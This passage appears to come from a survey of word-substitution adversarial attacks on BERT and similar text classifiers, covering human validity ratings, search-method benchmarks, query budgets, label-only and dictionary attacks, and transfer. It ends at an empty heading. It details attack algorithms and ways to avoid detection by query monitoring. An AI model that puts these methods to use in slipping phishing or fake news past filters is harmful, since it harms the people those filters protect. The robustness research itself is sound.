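Hauser and colleagues studied four attacks on BERT, using AG News and Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. For each attack, they showed workers 100 swaps with a few words of context and highlighted the changed word. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, with 5 meaning "somewhat agree". Hauser and colleagues counted a swap as valid if its average rating was at least 5, and an attack as valid only if all its swaps were.

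Let q be the share of valid swaps and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change i words. If the swaps are independent, the share of valid attacks is

p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so an attack's chance of being valid is 24% with one swap, 5.8% with two, and 1.4% with three.

| Attack | Average rating | Valid swaps | Estimated valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
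| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly less than 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | less than 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

Hauser and colleagues conclude that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks don't preserve meaning. They acknowledge that the swaps aren't independent but consider the estimate generous to the attacks, because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes. The estimate could also be too harsh, because some texts probably need only a few close synonyms to fool BERT, while others need many bad ones. If every text had either only valid swaps or only invalid ones, the share of TextFooler's successful attacks that preserve meaning would be closer to 24% than to 4%.

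Even if the estimate is correct, BERT wasn't necessarily right to change its answer in the other 96% of cases. A swap can change a detail and still leave the review favourable. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers recognised the correct sentiment almost as often in TextFooler's texts as in the originals. So whether most of TextFooler's successes are valid depends on whether the altered text has to keep its whole meaning or only its label.

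Hauser and colleagues also corrected TextFooler's sentence check so that it compares each new text with the original instead of the previous version. At the same threshold, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. They then tried several combinations of limits, all less strict than those of TFAdjusted:

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success, AG News | Success, Yelp |
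|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The sentence limit had a large effect here, whereas the word limit mattered most in the experiment by Morris and colleagues. The sentence check is more useful when it always compares the altered text with the original.

### A defence that uses random swaps

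Attacks often succeed with words that are rare in the classifier's training data. On AG News, the median word that TextFooler replaced occurred 736 times in that data, and the median substitute 18 times. Hauser and colleagues therefore trained BERT on such words. For each batch of training texts, they used the gradient to pick the most important 40% of the words and replaced them with random neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors, favouring more distant ones. They then trained BERT on both the original and altered texts.

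In the second step, when the classifier receives a text, the program makes eight copies, randomly replaces 40% of the words in each (except stop words), and adds up BERT's scores for all eight. The training step alone reduced TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. Both steps together reduced it to 3.9% on AG News and 4.4% on Yelp, while accuracy on unaltered texts fell by less than one point.

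The results for the second step are probably too optimistic. The attacker searched for texts that fooled BERT without the random replacements, which Hauser and colleagues applied only to the finished texts. A real attacker would query the whole system and could look for texts that survive the replacements. Hauser and colleagues leave this test to future work, but they expect such an attack to be difficult because the replacements make the search less reliable.

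### Good substitutes that the strict limits reject

Morris and colleagues chose a word threshold at which people agree on average, so some pairs below it are still good substitutes. Hauser and colleagues raise this objection, and their survey included valid swaps with lower scores.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* includes ten randomly chosen attacks on reviews. TextFooler succeeded on nine of the ten reviews, and TFAdjusted succeeded on one. Some of the rejected changes were clearly bad, such as "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" and "powerful" to "pompous". But the strict limits also blocked a change that most readers would probably accept, from "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". That change had switched BERT's prediction from negative to positive with 86.6% confidence.

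In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) estimated how much the strict limits reduce the attack's success rate. They ran TextFooler and TFAdjusted against RoBERTa on 1,000 texts per dataset, and five annotators checked up to 100 successful attacks from each run. The "real" success rate counts only the successful attacks that the annotators considered similar in meaning to the original. The table includes results for two sentence encoders, the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) and the researchers' own (SPE).

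| Attack and encoder | MR, success | MR, real success | Yelp, success | Yelp, real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, USE | 96.4% | 41.5% | 90.5% | 7.2% |
| TextFooler, SPE | 89.0% | 61.4% | 87.4% | 36.7% |
| TFAdjusted, USE | 0.3% | – | 0.3% | – |
| TFAdjusted, SPE | 12.6% | 11.8% | 8.2% | 4.5% |

With SPE, the annotators accepted nearly all of TFAdjusted's successes on MR, but TextFooler found acceptable texts for about five times as many sentences. By this measure, the strict limits rejected most of the acceptable attacks as well as the unacceptable ones. TFAdjusted almost never succeeded with USE, perhaps because Morris and colleagues had chosen its sentence-similarity threshold for a different encoder.

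SPE averages the sentence vectors of seven small classifiers trained on labelled data. It gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.63, while USE gives them 0.90. Two of the classifiers were trained on SST-2 and Yelp reviews, so SPE is probably better at detecting changes in sentiment than other changes in meaning.

The real success rates may be too high, though. Herel and colleagues asked annotators whether the two sentences had "similar meaning", which is close to the wording Morris and colleagues had warned against, and told them to ignore typos and grammatical errors. A pair also counted as similar even if the annotators leaned only slightly towards agreeing.

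### Attackers who don't need perfect text

Strict limits suit attackers who have to hide every change, but not all do. Morris and colleagues mention people who distribute illegal PDFs, whose readers know someone has altered the file and don't mind as long as they can understand it. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that security research should start from what real attackers want, and propose a simple rule-based attack for this purpose. But Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that fake news and phishing emails have to convince human readers, so strange text may get past the filter and still not convince them.

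A success rate of 5% can also be enough for an attacker with many texts. If each of 20 messages independently has a 5.3% chance of getting past a filter, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.947^20 ≈ 66%.

The title *BERT is Robust!* is therefore broader than the results support. BERT resists most attacks that use only very close synonyms from the counter-fitted vectors, but attackers may have other words to choose from.

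### How later papers set their limits

Later researchers didn't settle on one standard. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) uses a minimum word similarity of 0.9 in its constrained tests, while Li and colleagues set the sentence similarity threshold at 0.84 in their comparison of defences. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) still uses TextFooler and PWWS to measure robustness. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes counter-fitted neighbours as "previously vetted" synonyms, a description that the human ratings contradict.

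*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites the findings of Morris and colleagues and of Dyrmishi and colleagues as a reason to attack single characters instead of swapping words. *perturber* (2026), a service that rewrites questions to test language models, had a large language model judge whether its edits preserved the meaning. Word-level edits scored 0.74 and formatting changes scored 1.00. Selecting edits that fool a classifier tends to favour bad substitutes, but *perturber* didn't select its word-level edits this way.

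## Search methods compared on equal terms

Papers that propose a new search method often also change the substitute words or the constraints, so a higher success rate may come from a larger search space instead of a better search. Yoo and colleagues give an extreme example, an attack based on Metropolis-Hastings sampling (a form of random search). Its designers reported that it beat the genetic attack, but they had set no constraints to preserve the meaning of the text.

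The papers on PWWS and the particle-swarm attack compared search methods within the same search space, but each covered only a few. Yoo and colleagues tested a wider range of methods in three fixed search spaces.

### The design of the benchmark

Each search space combines a candidate source with its own similarity limits:

- Counter-fitted vectors, with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the two words and a minimum BERTScore of 0.9 between the two texts. BERTScore matches each token of one text with the most similar token of the other, using BERT's vectors.
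- HowNet, with the same minimum BERTScore but no limit on word similarity.
- WordNet, with a minimum similarity of 0.9 under the Universal Sentence Encoder and no limit on word similarity.

All three search spaces require substitutes to match the original word's part of speech, prohibit changes to stop words, and allow each word to change only once. Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT and an LSTM on Yelp and MR, and BERT alone on SNLI, which makes 15 combinations of victim model, dataset and search space. They used 1,000 texts each from Yelp and SNLI and 500 from MR.

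The comparison used attacks built in the TextAttack library of Morris and colleagues, where the search method is a separate component. It also corrected a flaw in the genetic and swarm attacks, whose original programs could combine two valid texts into one that broke the constraints.

### Greedy search, beam search and ranking

Every method scores an altered text x′ as 1 − F_y(x′), where F_y is the victim model's probability for the correct label y. Plain greedy search tries every permitted substitute at every position, makes the highest-scoring swap, and repeats the process on the new text. Beam search does the same but keeps the b highest-scoring texts after each round, where b is the beam width, so plain greedy search is beam search with b = 1.

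A wider beam can avoid some dead ends. In the earlier example with three possible swaps, greedy search got stuck after swap A. A beam of two keeps both A and B, tries adding C to B in the next round, and succeeds.

Ranked greedy search, the method behind TextFooler, fixes the order of the words at the start and visits each word once. Yoo and colleagues tested four measures of a word's importance:

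- the rise in the score when the attack replaces the word with an "unknown" token;
- the rise when it deletes the word;
- the PWWS score, which also counts the gain from the word's best substitute;
- the size of the loss gradient for the word, which requires white-box access.

They also tried the words in random order as a control. The genetic and swarm searches kept their original settings.

### How many queries each search needs

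Let W be the number of words and T the number of substitutes per word. Ranking the words by deletion takes W queries, and testing every substitute once takes W × T more, so the total grows in proportion to W × T.

Plain greedy search tests up to W × T swaps in every round and can run for up to W rounds, so the number of tests grows as W² × T. Beam search does this for b texts at once, so its number of tests grows as b × W² × T.

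These formulas ignore constant factors and assume the search runs to the end. The table gives their values for 20 words with 8 substitutes each. The exact maximum is lower for greedy and beam search because each changed word drops out of later rounds. The last column assumes the third swap changes the label.

| Search | Formula | Value | Exact maximum | Three swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by deletion | W × T | 160 | 180 | 44 |
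| Plain greedy | W² × T | 3,200 | 1,680 | 456 |
| Beam of eight | 8 × W² × T | 25,600 | 12,320 | 2,528 |

For three swaps, ranked search takes 44 queries, 20 to order the words and 8 for each of the three words it visits. Plain greedy search takes 456, with 160 in the first round, 152 in the second and 144 in the third. Beam search with a beam of eight takes 2,528. Its first round also takes 160 because it has only the original text, but the next two rounds take eight times as many queries as greedy search.

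The number of queries in the genetic search grows as g × p × T, where p is the population size and g is the number of rounds. The swarm search also tries every position for each text, so its query count grows as g × p × W × T. With a population of 60 texts and 20 rounds, the formulas give 9,600 queries for the genetic search and 192,000 for the swarm search on the same sentence, though most successful searches stop long before that.

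### Results on long reviews

The table shows the success rate against BERT on Yelp in per cent, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Search | Counter-fitted | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9 (61) | 53.9 (118) | 72.3 (279) |
| Ranked by deletion | 33.7 (189) | 54.3 (238) | 91.9 (364) |
| Ranked by PWWS | 35.3 (259) | 58.2 (395) | 95.1 (1,300) |
| Plain greedy | 39.5 (810) | 63.2 (1,480) | 93.2 (3,668) |
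| Genetic | 37.6 (5,098) | 62.1 (8,257) | 89.3 (11,015) |
| Beam of eight | 42.7 (5,546) | 67.3 (9,674) | 95.6 (19,810) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2 (20,279) | 74.9 (28,971) | 96.6 (62,346) |

With counter-fitted candidates, swarm search had a success rate 13.5 percentage points higher than ranking by deletion but used over 100 times as many queries. Plain greedy search succeeded more often than genetic search with less than a sixth of the queries.

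Changing the search space had a much larger effect. The success rate of ranking by deletion rose from 33.7% with counter-fitted candidates to 91.9% with HowNet, a gain of 58 points. A search that needs little compute was almost twice as successful in the HowNet space as the best search was in the counter-fitted space.

The candidate source can't account for all of this gain, because only the counter-fitted space has a limit on word similarity. That limit had the largest effect in the strict version of TextFooler, so it probably explains much of the difference here too. Yoo and colleagues also didn't ask human readers whether the altered texts kept their labels.

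The search method mattered more on MR. With HowNet candidates, ranking by deletion fooled BERT on 53.6% of the sentences, PWWS on 73.6%, plain greedy search on 78.6% and the swarm on 82.4%. A likely reason is the BERTScore limit, which allows only one or two swaps in a 20-word sentence. If the attack uses its first swap to replace an important word with a poor substitute, the limit may block the swap that would have worked. PWWS and plain greedy search test the substitutes before they choose a word, so they make this mistake less often.

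PWWS needs extra queries to measure the importance of every word, so plain greedy search uses fewer queries when one swap is enough. PWWS used more queries than plain greedy search in 8 of the 15 cases, and its success rate was about 1.5 points lower on average.

### Fixed query budgets and text length

Real attackers may only be able to make a limited number of queries. Yoo and colleagues therefore calculated each method's success rate at every query limit up to 20,000 per text on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI.

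On Yelp and MR, the ranked searches did well with small query budgets, but plain greedy and beam search overtook them as the budget grew. The genetic and swarm searches did worse. Random order and the gradient ranking led at the smallest budgets because they can test substitutes immediately, while ranking by deletion first needs about one query per word. At larger budgets, ranking by deletion did better than random order.

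Ranking has an advantage on long texts because the number of queries it needs grows in proportion to text length. An average Yelp review is about 7.6 times as long as an MR sentence. With counter-fitted candidates and BERT as the victim, ranking by deletion needed 6.5 times as many queries on Yelp as on MR (189 against 29), while plain greedy search needed 23 times as many (810 against 35).

On SNLI, ranking hardly paid for itself. With counter-fitted candidates, the results against BERT were:

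| Search | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 18.3% | 5 |
| Plain greedy | 19.8% | 7 |
| Ranked by deletion | 18.5% | 22 |
| Beam of eight | 20.1% | 18 |

Ranking took about 17 queries, more than plain greedy search needed for the whole attack. An average hypothesis has only eight words, so the program seems to have ranked the words of the premise too. The strict limits also left so few substitutes that trying them all took fewer queries than ranking the words. HowNet supplied more substitutes, and with it ranking by deletion took 47 queries against 77 for plain greedy search, with a success rate of 84.8% against 87.3%.

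### The advice and its limits

Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and ranked greedy search for longer texts or when time is short. When success rate is all that matters, they recommend beam search or particle swarm. Averaged over the 15 cases, particle swarm's success rate was only 1.2 percentage points higher than beam search's with a beam width of eight, and it usually needed several times as many queries.

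Beam search also changed fewer words. In the Yelp reviews where every method fooled BERT using counter-fitted candidates, it changed 3.2% of the words, compared with 6.6% for the swarm and 6.9% for ranking by deletion. In an average review, that is about five words instead of ten.

The advice leaves out plain greedy search, which may be the best compromise for many long texts. It changed 3.4% of the words in the same reviews. It used about a seventh as many queries as beam search with a width of eight, and its success rate was 3.2 points lower.

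The query counts are also less certain than they look. Yoo and colleagues describe them as averages per successfully attacked text, so they may leave out queries made in failed attacks. For the genetic search on MR with counter-fitted candidates, they report 516 queries, while *Don't Search for a Search Method* reports 2,659 for what should be the same test.

### When random choice is almost as good

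*Don't Search for a Search Method* questions whether the benchmark can distinguish good searches from bad ones. At a word similarity of 0.9, a word in the counter-fitted vectors has an average of only 0.72 permitted neighbours, and the other constraints remove some of those, leaving few substitutions to choose from.

The paper tested a method that visits the words in random order, tries one random substitute for each, and keeps it if it helps the attack. A second version repeats this until the label changes or it reaches a limit. The table compares both versions with other searches against BERT on MR, with success rates in per cent and query counts in brackets. The relaxed limits lower both similarity thresholds from 0.9 to 0.7.

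| Search | Strict limits | Relaxed limits | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one round | 11.5 (5) | 33.6 (9) | 68.3 (12) |
| Random, repeated | 17.3 (15) | 63.9 (18) | 98.7 (16) |
| Ranked by deletion | 17.0 (30) | 78.8 (68) | 99.8 (148) |
| Plain greedy | 20.6 (35) | 84.6 (209) | 100.0 (1,112) |
| Beam of eight | 21.8 (175) | 90.2 (933) | 100.0 (2,504) |

Under the strict limits, repeated random choice matched ranking by deletion while using half as many queries. Without limits, it succeeded almost every time with 16 queries. However, it is allowed to change the same word more than once, which gives it an unfair advantage.

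The paper concludes that the victim models are too easy to fool and the constraints too strict for useful research on search methods. But its own results under the relaxed limits show a clear benefit from searching: beam search with a width of eight beats repeated random choice by 26 points. However, human readers reject many of the swaps that a threshold of 0.7 allows.

### Better searches in the original search spaces

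Other researchers took published attacks and replaced only the search. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses local search. Each round tests adding a swap, undoing one, or exchanging one for another, and makes the change that raises the score most. The search stops when no single change helps. It would still get stuck at swap A in the earlier example, because undoing A or exchanging it for B or C lowers the score at first.

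*Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) uses Bayesian optimisation. The attack fits a statistical model to the texts it has already tried, uses the model to predict the victim's scores for new texts, and queries those with the highest expected improvement. The model treats texts as similar if they share many words, and it learns from the results which positions matter most. The attack can therefore revise its estimate of a word's importance as it runs, whereas TextFooler and PWWS fix their estimates at the start.

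In each row of the table, the two searches use the same search space. The figures are success rates in per cent, with query counts in brackets.

| Data and victim | Original search | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| MR, BERT | TextFooler: 78.6 (128) | Local search: 92.9 (614) |
| SST-2, BERT | Particle swarm: 89.4 (1,642) | Local search: 89.6 (344) |
| SNLI, simple network | Genetic: 33.8 (2,989) | Local search: 42.8 (128) |
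| AG News, BERT | PWWS: 57.1 (367) | Bayesian: 77.4 (217) |
| AG News, BERT | TextFooler: 84.7 (346) | Bayesian: 96.0 (154) |
| Yelp, BERT | Particle swarm: 98.8 (86,611) | Bayesian: 98.8 (283) |

The ranked searches miss many texts in their own search spaces that would fool the classifier. In a sample of 500 news items, PWWS fooled BERT on 267, and the Bayesian attack fooled it on 363, including 262 of the 267. The swarm missed few, if any, of the texts that the other searches found on SST-2 and Yelp, but it used far more queries than necessary.

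Liu and colleagues also tested whether the attacker's objective is submodular, which would guarantee a good result for greedy search. It was submodular for only one of 300 texts. Greedy search could still work well, because even a tiny violation fails the test. In the paper's example, the probabilities involved are a few hundred-thousandths. Yoo and colleagues had suggested that the problem may be approximately submodular, and the small gap between greedy and beam search in most of their results is consistent with that.

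### Wider beams or more substitutes

*BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) measured the effects of beam width and candidate source separately. Its beam search visits words in order of importance, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text. Against BERT on MR, widening the beam from one to ten raised the success rate from 89.0% to 92.6% and the number of queries from 101 to 516. Adding BERT's predictions to the substitutes from word vectors raised the success rate more, from 89.0% to 95.3%, and took only 140 queries. It also reduced the share of words changed from 15.3% to 11.7%.

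Very wide beams bring little further benefit. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* tested widths from 10 to 100 on 30 texts, against a propaganda detector already trained on adversarial examples. The success rate rose from 93% at a width of 10 to 100% at a width of 20, while queries rose from 531 to 1,334. At a width of 100, the attack needed 16,500 queries, and the composite score for success and similarity had risen only from 0.47 to 0.55. The researchers increased the number of substitutes along with the beam width, so even this gain may not come from the wider beam.

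A thorough search can also find more bad substitutes if the constraints allow them. This version of BeamAttack took its substitutes from a masked language model and could also delete words. Human judges found that 7% of a sample of its texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. In one text, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". Nearly all the judged texts came from attacks on a hardened fact-checking model, which is probably harder to attack than an ordinary classifier.

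Some recent papers account for how much searching each attack does. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) groups its rival attacks by budget, with ranked search and a beam of two in the low group, beams of five in the middle, and a beam of ten and the genetic search in the high group. *PivotAttack* compares label-only attacks under limited query budgets. But unequal comparisons still appear. Singh and colleagues compared their 2026 genetic attack with two rivals that used different substitutes and stricter constraints.

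## Attacks with few queries, labels only or no access

TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review to attack BERT, and every query had to return the victim's class probabilities. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out that most commercial services return only a label, that queries cost money, and that a stream of nearly identical texts may expose the attacker. Enhos and colleagues add that providers watch for accounts that send many queries. Attackers therefore have reasons to use only labels, to do most of the work in advance, or to avoid querying the victim model until the text is finished.

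### Learning from flipped labels

An attacker who sees only labels learns nothing from a swap until the label flips. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by first replacing words at random until the classifier gets the label wrong. Undoing a swap in the resulting text often restores the correct label, which shows that the swap mattered.

Each word has five options: the word itself and its four nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors. TextHacker keeps a table with a weight for every option at every position, all zero at first, and repeats four steps:

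1. Choose up to five of the changed words. The chance of choosing position i is proportional to 1 − sigmoid(Wᵢ), where Wᵢ is the sum of the weights at that position, so the attack prefers positions with low totals.
2. Replace each chosen word with the original word or with another candidate, preferring candidates with high weights.
3. Query the victim. Keep the new text if the label is still wrong, and otherwise return to the previous text.
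4. If the label is still wrong, add 0.5 to the weight of each new word and subtract 1 from the weight of the word it replaced. If the correct label has come back, subtract 0.5 from the new word and add 1 to the old one.

Suppose the attack has changed "funny" to "amusing" and "film" to "flick". It replaces "amusing" with "humorous", and the label stays wrong, so the total for that position falls to −0.5. It then restores "film", but this brings back the correct label, so it returns to "flick" and the total for that position rises to 0.5. The next draw has a 62% chance of selecting the first position and a 38% chance of selecting the second. If the attack selects the first and can restore "funny", only the change to "film" is left.

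When several words change in one step, they all get the same credit, so individual entries in the table can be misleading. TextHacker also keeps four texts and recombines them, much like a genetic algorithm. When the query budget runs out, it returns the text with the fewest changes.

### Label-only attacks at equal budgets

Earlier label-only attacks also begin with random swaps. The attack by Maheshwary and colleagues restores original words where it can, then uses a genetic algorithm to make the text more similar to the original. TextHoaxer represents the changes as a matrix of shifts in word-vector space and adjusts it with estimated gradients. LeapAttack moves the text towards the point where the label flips, estimates the gradient there, and picks words that lie in that direction.

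Yu and colleagues gave each attack 2,000 queries per text for classification and 500 for entailment, and counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than 25% of the words. These are the success rates against BERT in per cent. The last two attacks also use the victim's scores.

| Data | Maheshwary and colleagues | TextHoaxer | TextHacker | Genetic attack, with scores | Particle swarm, with scores |
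|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 54.7 | 52.0 | 63.2 | 40.5 | 45.8 |
| IMDB | 77.0 | 78.8 | 81.5 | 50.9 | 60.3 |
| MR | 65.8 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 65.6 | 74.4 |
| Yelp | 57.1 | 58.3 | 63.2 | 36.6 | 47.9 |
| SNLI | 57.2 | 61.0 | 70.3 | 67.2 | 70.7 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 58.3 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 67.6 | 72.0 |

TextHacker beat the other label-only attacks on every dataset. On IMDB it also changed fewer words, 3.4% (seven words in an average review) compared with about 5% (ten or eleven words). The weight table accounts for most of that difference. Without it, the success rate fell only to 79.6%, but the share of changed words rose to 6.2%.

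TextHacker's lead over the two score-based attacks depends heavily on their population size. Both use large populations, so each round takes many queries. With a population of four, the genetic attack succeeded on 88.2% of the IMDB reviews, more than TextHacker did, though it changed 9.4% of the words.

On one favourable MR review, TextHacker made three changes, including "wonderfully" to "marvellously". The attack by Maheshwary and colleagues made eight, and it replaced "heroine" with "smack", apparently as a synonym for the drug heroin. TextHacker's swaps can be just as bad, as when it changed a news item's "trojan horse which infects cellphones" to "a troy horse which injury cellphones". Twenty volunteers classified altered texts from a sample of only 20 MR reviews. Their answers matched the original label 84.5% of the time for TextHacker, compared with 79.0% and 81.5% for the other two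 label-only attacks.

Yu and colleagues also attacked Amazon's sentiment service, again with 20 reviews. TextHacker succeeded on 15 and the two rival attacks on 13 each. All three worked on a commercial service, but the difference between them is too small to mean much.

They did not test LeapAttack. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *SEP-Attack*, along with HQA-Attack, a more recent label-only attack, using a much smaller budget of 100 queries per text. The table shows success rates against BERT in per cent.

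| Attack | Access | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Scores | 47.1 | 18.8 | 14.8 | 7.1 |
| Bayesian attack | Scores | 61.7 | 40.5 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
| LeapAttack | Labels | 63.1 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 26.1 |
| HQA-Attack | Labels | 61.4 | 33.0 | 34.4 | 27.8 |

TextFooler did worst, even though it has access to the classifier's scores, because ranking the words uses up much of the query budget, and all of it for most IMDB reviews. The label-only attacks don't rank words, and random swaps can produce a wrong label within a few tries.

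*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) saves queries when it refines its random starting text. It restores original words one at a time, recalculating after each restoration which word would most improve similarity to the original text. For words that have to stay changed, it looks for closer synonyms, using a sentence encoder to estimate the search direction without querying the victim model.

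LBA, an attack that Guo and colleagues published in July 2026, scores each text before querying the classifier. The score is an estimate of how much the changed position matters, based on earlier flips, multiplied by a quality measure that combines similarity, fluency, grammar and the share of changed words. LBA usually discards low-scoring texts without a query. Unlike a greedy search, it can also return to any position it has changed. Guo and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier label-only attacks on six models, including GPT-4o.

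### Preparing the swaps in advance

The attack by Enhos and colleagues gets its speed from a dictionary of swaps. To build it, they took the 200 most frequent words in IMDB reviews, leaving out stop words and names, and ran a modified TextFooler many times on reviews that contained them. They recorded which swaps flipped the label and in which direction. Each swap from w to w′ then received a score:

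Score = C + L + F − S ± ε.

C is the drop in the victim's confidence in the correct label. L comes from LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to slightly altered versions of the text. F is the share of all swaps tried for w that replaced it with w′ and flipped the label, and S is meant to penalise lost meaning. The last term makes the score adaptive, since the score rises when a swap works in a new attack and falls when the swap fails.

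The printed formula for S seems to have the wrong sign. It takes the similarity to the original with the swap in place and subtracts the similarity with the swap undone. A swap that damages the meaning makes S negative, so subtracting it raises the score.

For a new review, the attack queries the victim once to get the label, which determines which of two dictionaries of swaps to use. For example, replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" helps turn a positive prediction negative, but the reverse swap doesn't help with a negative review. The attack applies the highest-scoring swaps until the label changes or it has tried 30, then undoes any that weren't needed. As described, these steps use only the victim's labels.

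| Attack on BERT, IMDB | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99.01% | 106.73 |
| Explain2Attack | 99.36% | 39.26 |
| Dictionary, first scores | 98.51% | 29.11 |
| Dictionary, after 2,000 attacks | 99.70% | 27.49 |
| Dictionary from a similar model, after 2,000 attacks | 99.29% | 30.01 |

Explain2Attack also learns in advance which words to replace, but doesn't rank the substitutes. The adaptive scoring saved fewer than two queries per text, so most of the benefit comes from the dictionary.

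These query counts exclude the preparation, which for the main result required attacking the victim itself many times. The last row is therefore more realistic, and its results are almost as good. A dictionary made with BERT even worked on a convolutional network, with 96.77% success and 35.26 queries before any adaptation. However, the victim may have been unusually weak. Enhos and colleagues trained their BERT on only 1,000 reviews, and TextFooler needed less than a tenth of the queries that Jin and colleagues had reported for IMDB.

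Five English teachers classified 100 of the altered texts and agreed with the original label for 95.6 of them on average. They also called the sentences "clunky" and "unnatural".

### Single words that flip many texts

A dictionary like this works because some words have a similar effect in many texts. Xu and colleagues measured how far this goes. For each word w in the vocabulary, they defined its flip capability as

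κ(w) = the share of correctly classified texts whose label changes when w replaces one of their words.

A word's κ is the share of texts whose predicted label changes when that word replaces another at some position, whatever this does to the meaning. Measuring κ for the roughly 30,000 words in BERT's vocabulary took 197 GPU hours on AG News and 115 on MR. The average word could flip 9.1% of the news items and 16.2% of the review sentences. The top 0.1%, about 30 words, could flip as many as 38.7% and 49.4%. In the attacks that Xu and colleagues examined, inserting the word "online" repeatedly caused business news to be classified as technology news.

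An attacker who knows these words only has to find the right position, without ranking the words of the text or testing synonyms. Trying one such word at every position in a 43-word news item takes at most 43 queries. Finding the words is the hard part. Using the first-order gradient formula to choose which replacements to check is faster than brute force, but it requires white-box access. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute a list of these words and leak it.

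Their own attack, SP-Attack, uses the saved queries to find better texts. It tries 50 potent words at every position, which gives 2,150 possible texts for a 43-word item, collects up to 50 that fool the classifier, and picks the one with the best combination of similarity and fluency. It succeeded on 82.7% of the news items and 93.5% of the MR sentences, always by changing a single word. Annotators judged that 87% of its news texts and 93% of its MR texts kept their label.

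### Transfer from one classifier to another

A transfer attack needs no queries to the victim model while the attacker is altering the text. Jin and colleagues tested how well TextFooler's texts transfer by collecting those that had fooled one model and measuring other models' accuracy on them, where higher accuracy means weaker transfer.

| IMDB: made against → tested on | Accuracy | SNLI: made against → tested on | Accuracy |
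|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional → LSTM | 84.9 | InferSent → ESIM | 62.7 |
| Convolutional → BERT | 90.2 | InferSent → BERT | 67.7 |
| LSTM → convolutional | 74.9 | ESIM → InferSent | 49.4 |
| LSTM → BERT | 87.9 | ESIM → BERT | 59.3 |
| BERT → convolutional | 84.1 | BERT → InferSent | 58.2 |
| BERT → LSTM | 85.1 | BERT → ESIM | 54.6 |

BERT classified 90.9% of the IMDB reviews correctly before any attack, so texts made against the LSTM lowered its accuracy by only about three points. On SNLI its accuracy fell by 22 to 30 points. Because the table includes only texts that fooled the first model, an attacker's success rate over all attempted texts is lower. The difference is small for TextFooler, which fools these models nearly every time, but an attack that succeeds on a tenth of the texts leaves few to transfer.

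Jin and colleagues conclude that adversarial texts made against BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best. Their table supports this when the target is ESIM, but texts made against a model other than BERT lowered accuracy more when the target was the convolutional network, the LSTM or InferSent.

Li and colleagues ran the same kind of test with BERT-Attack, though they don't say whether they left out texts that had failed against the first model:

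| IMDB: made against → tested on | Accuracy | MultiNLI: made against → tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM → BERT-base | 83 | ESIM → BERT-base | 60 |
| LSTM → BERT-large | 87 | ESIM → BERT-large | 59 |
| BERT-base → LSTM | 78 | BERT-base → ESIM | 59 |
| BERT-base → BERT-large | 86 | BERT-base → BERT-large | 43 |
| BERT-large → LSTM | 75 | BERT-large → ESIM | 60 |
| BERT-large → BERT-base | 71 | BERT-large → BERT-base | 45 |

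Transfer was again stronger on entailment, especially between the two sizes of BERT. The length of the texts may matter as much as the task, because changing one word affects any model more when the text is short. When Liu and colleagues tested BERT on adversarial texts that a particle-swarm attack had generated against a BiLSTM, its accuracy was 80.7% on IMDB, 69.5% on the short sentences of SST-2 and 61.4% on SNLI.

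It is also more likely to change the correct answer, in which case the second model should change its prediction too. In the human test on SST-2 by Zang and colleagues, readers agreed with the original label for 70.5% of the swarm attack's sentences that had fooled the BiLSTM, and BERT agreed with it for 69.5%. The samples were different, but some of the apparent transfer is probably BERT correctly classifying sentences whose meaning has changed.

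### Several stand-ins at once

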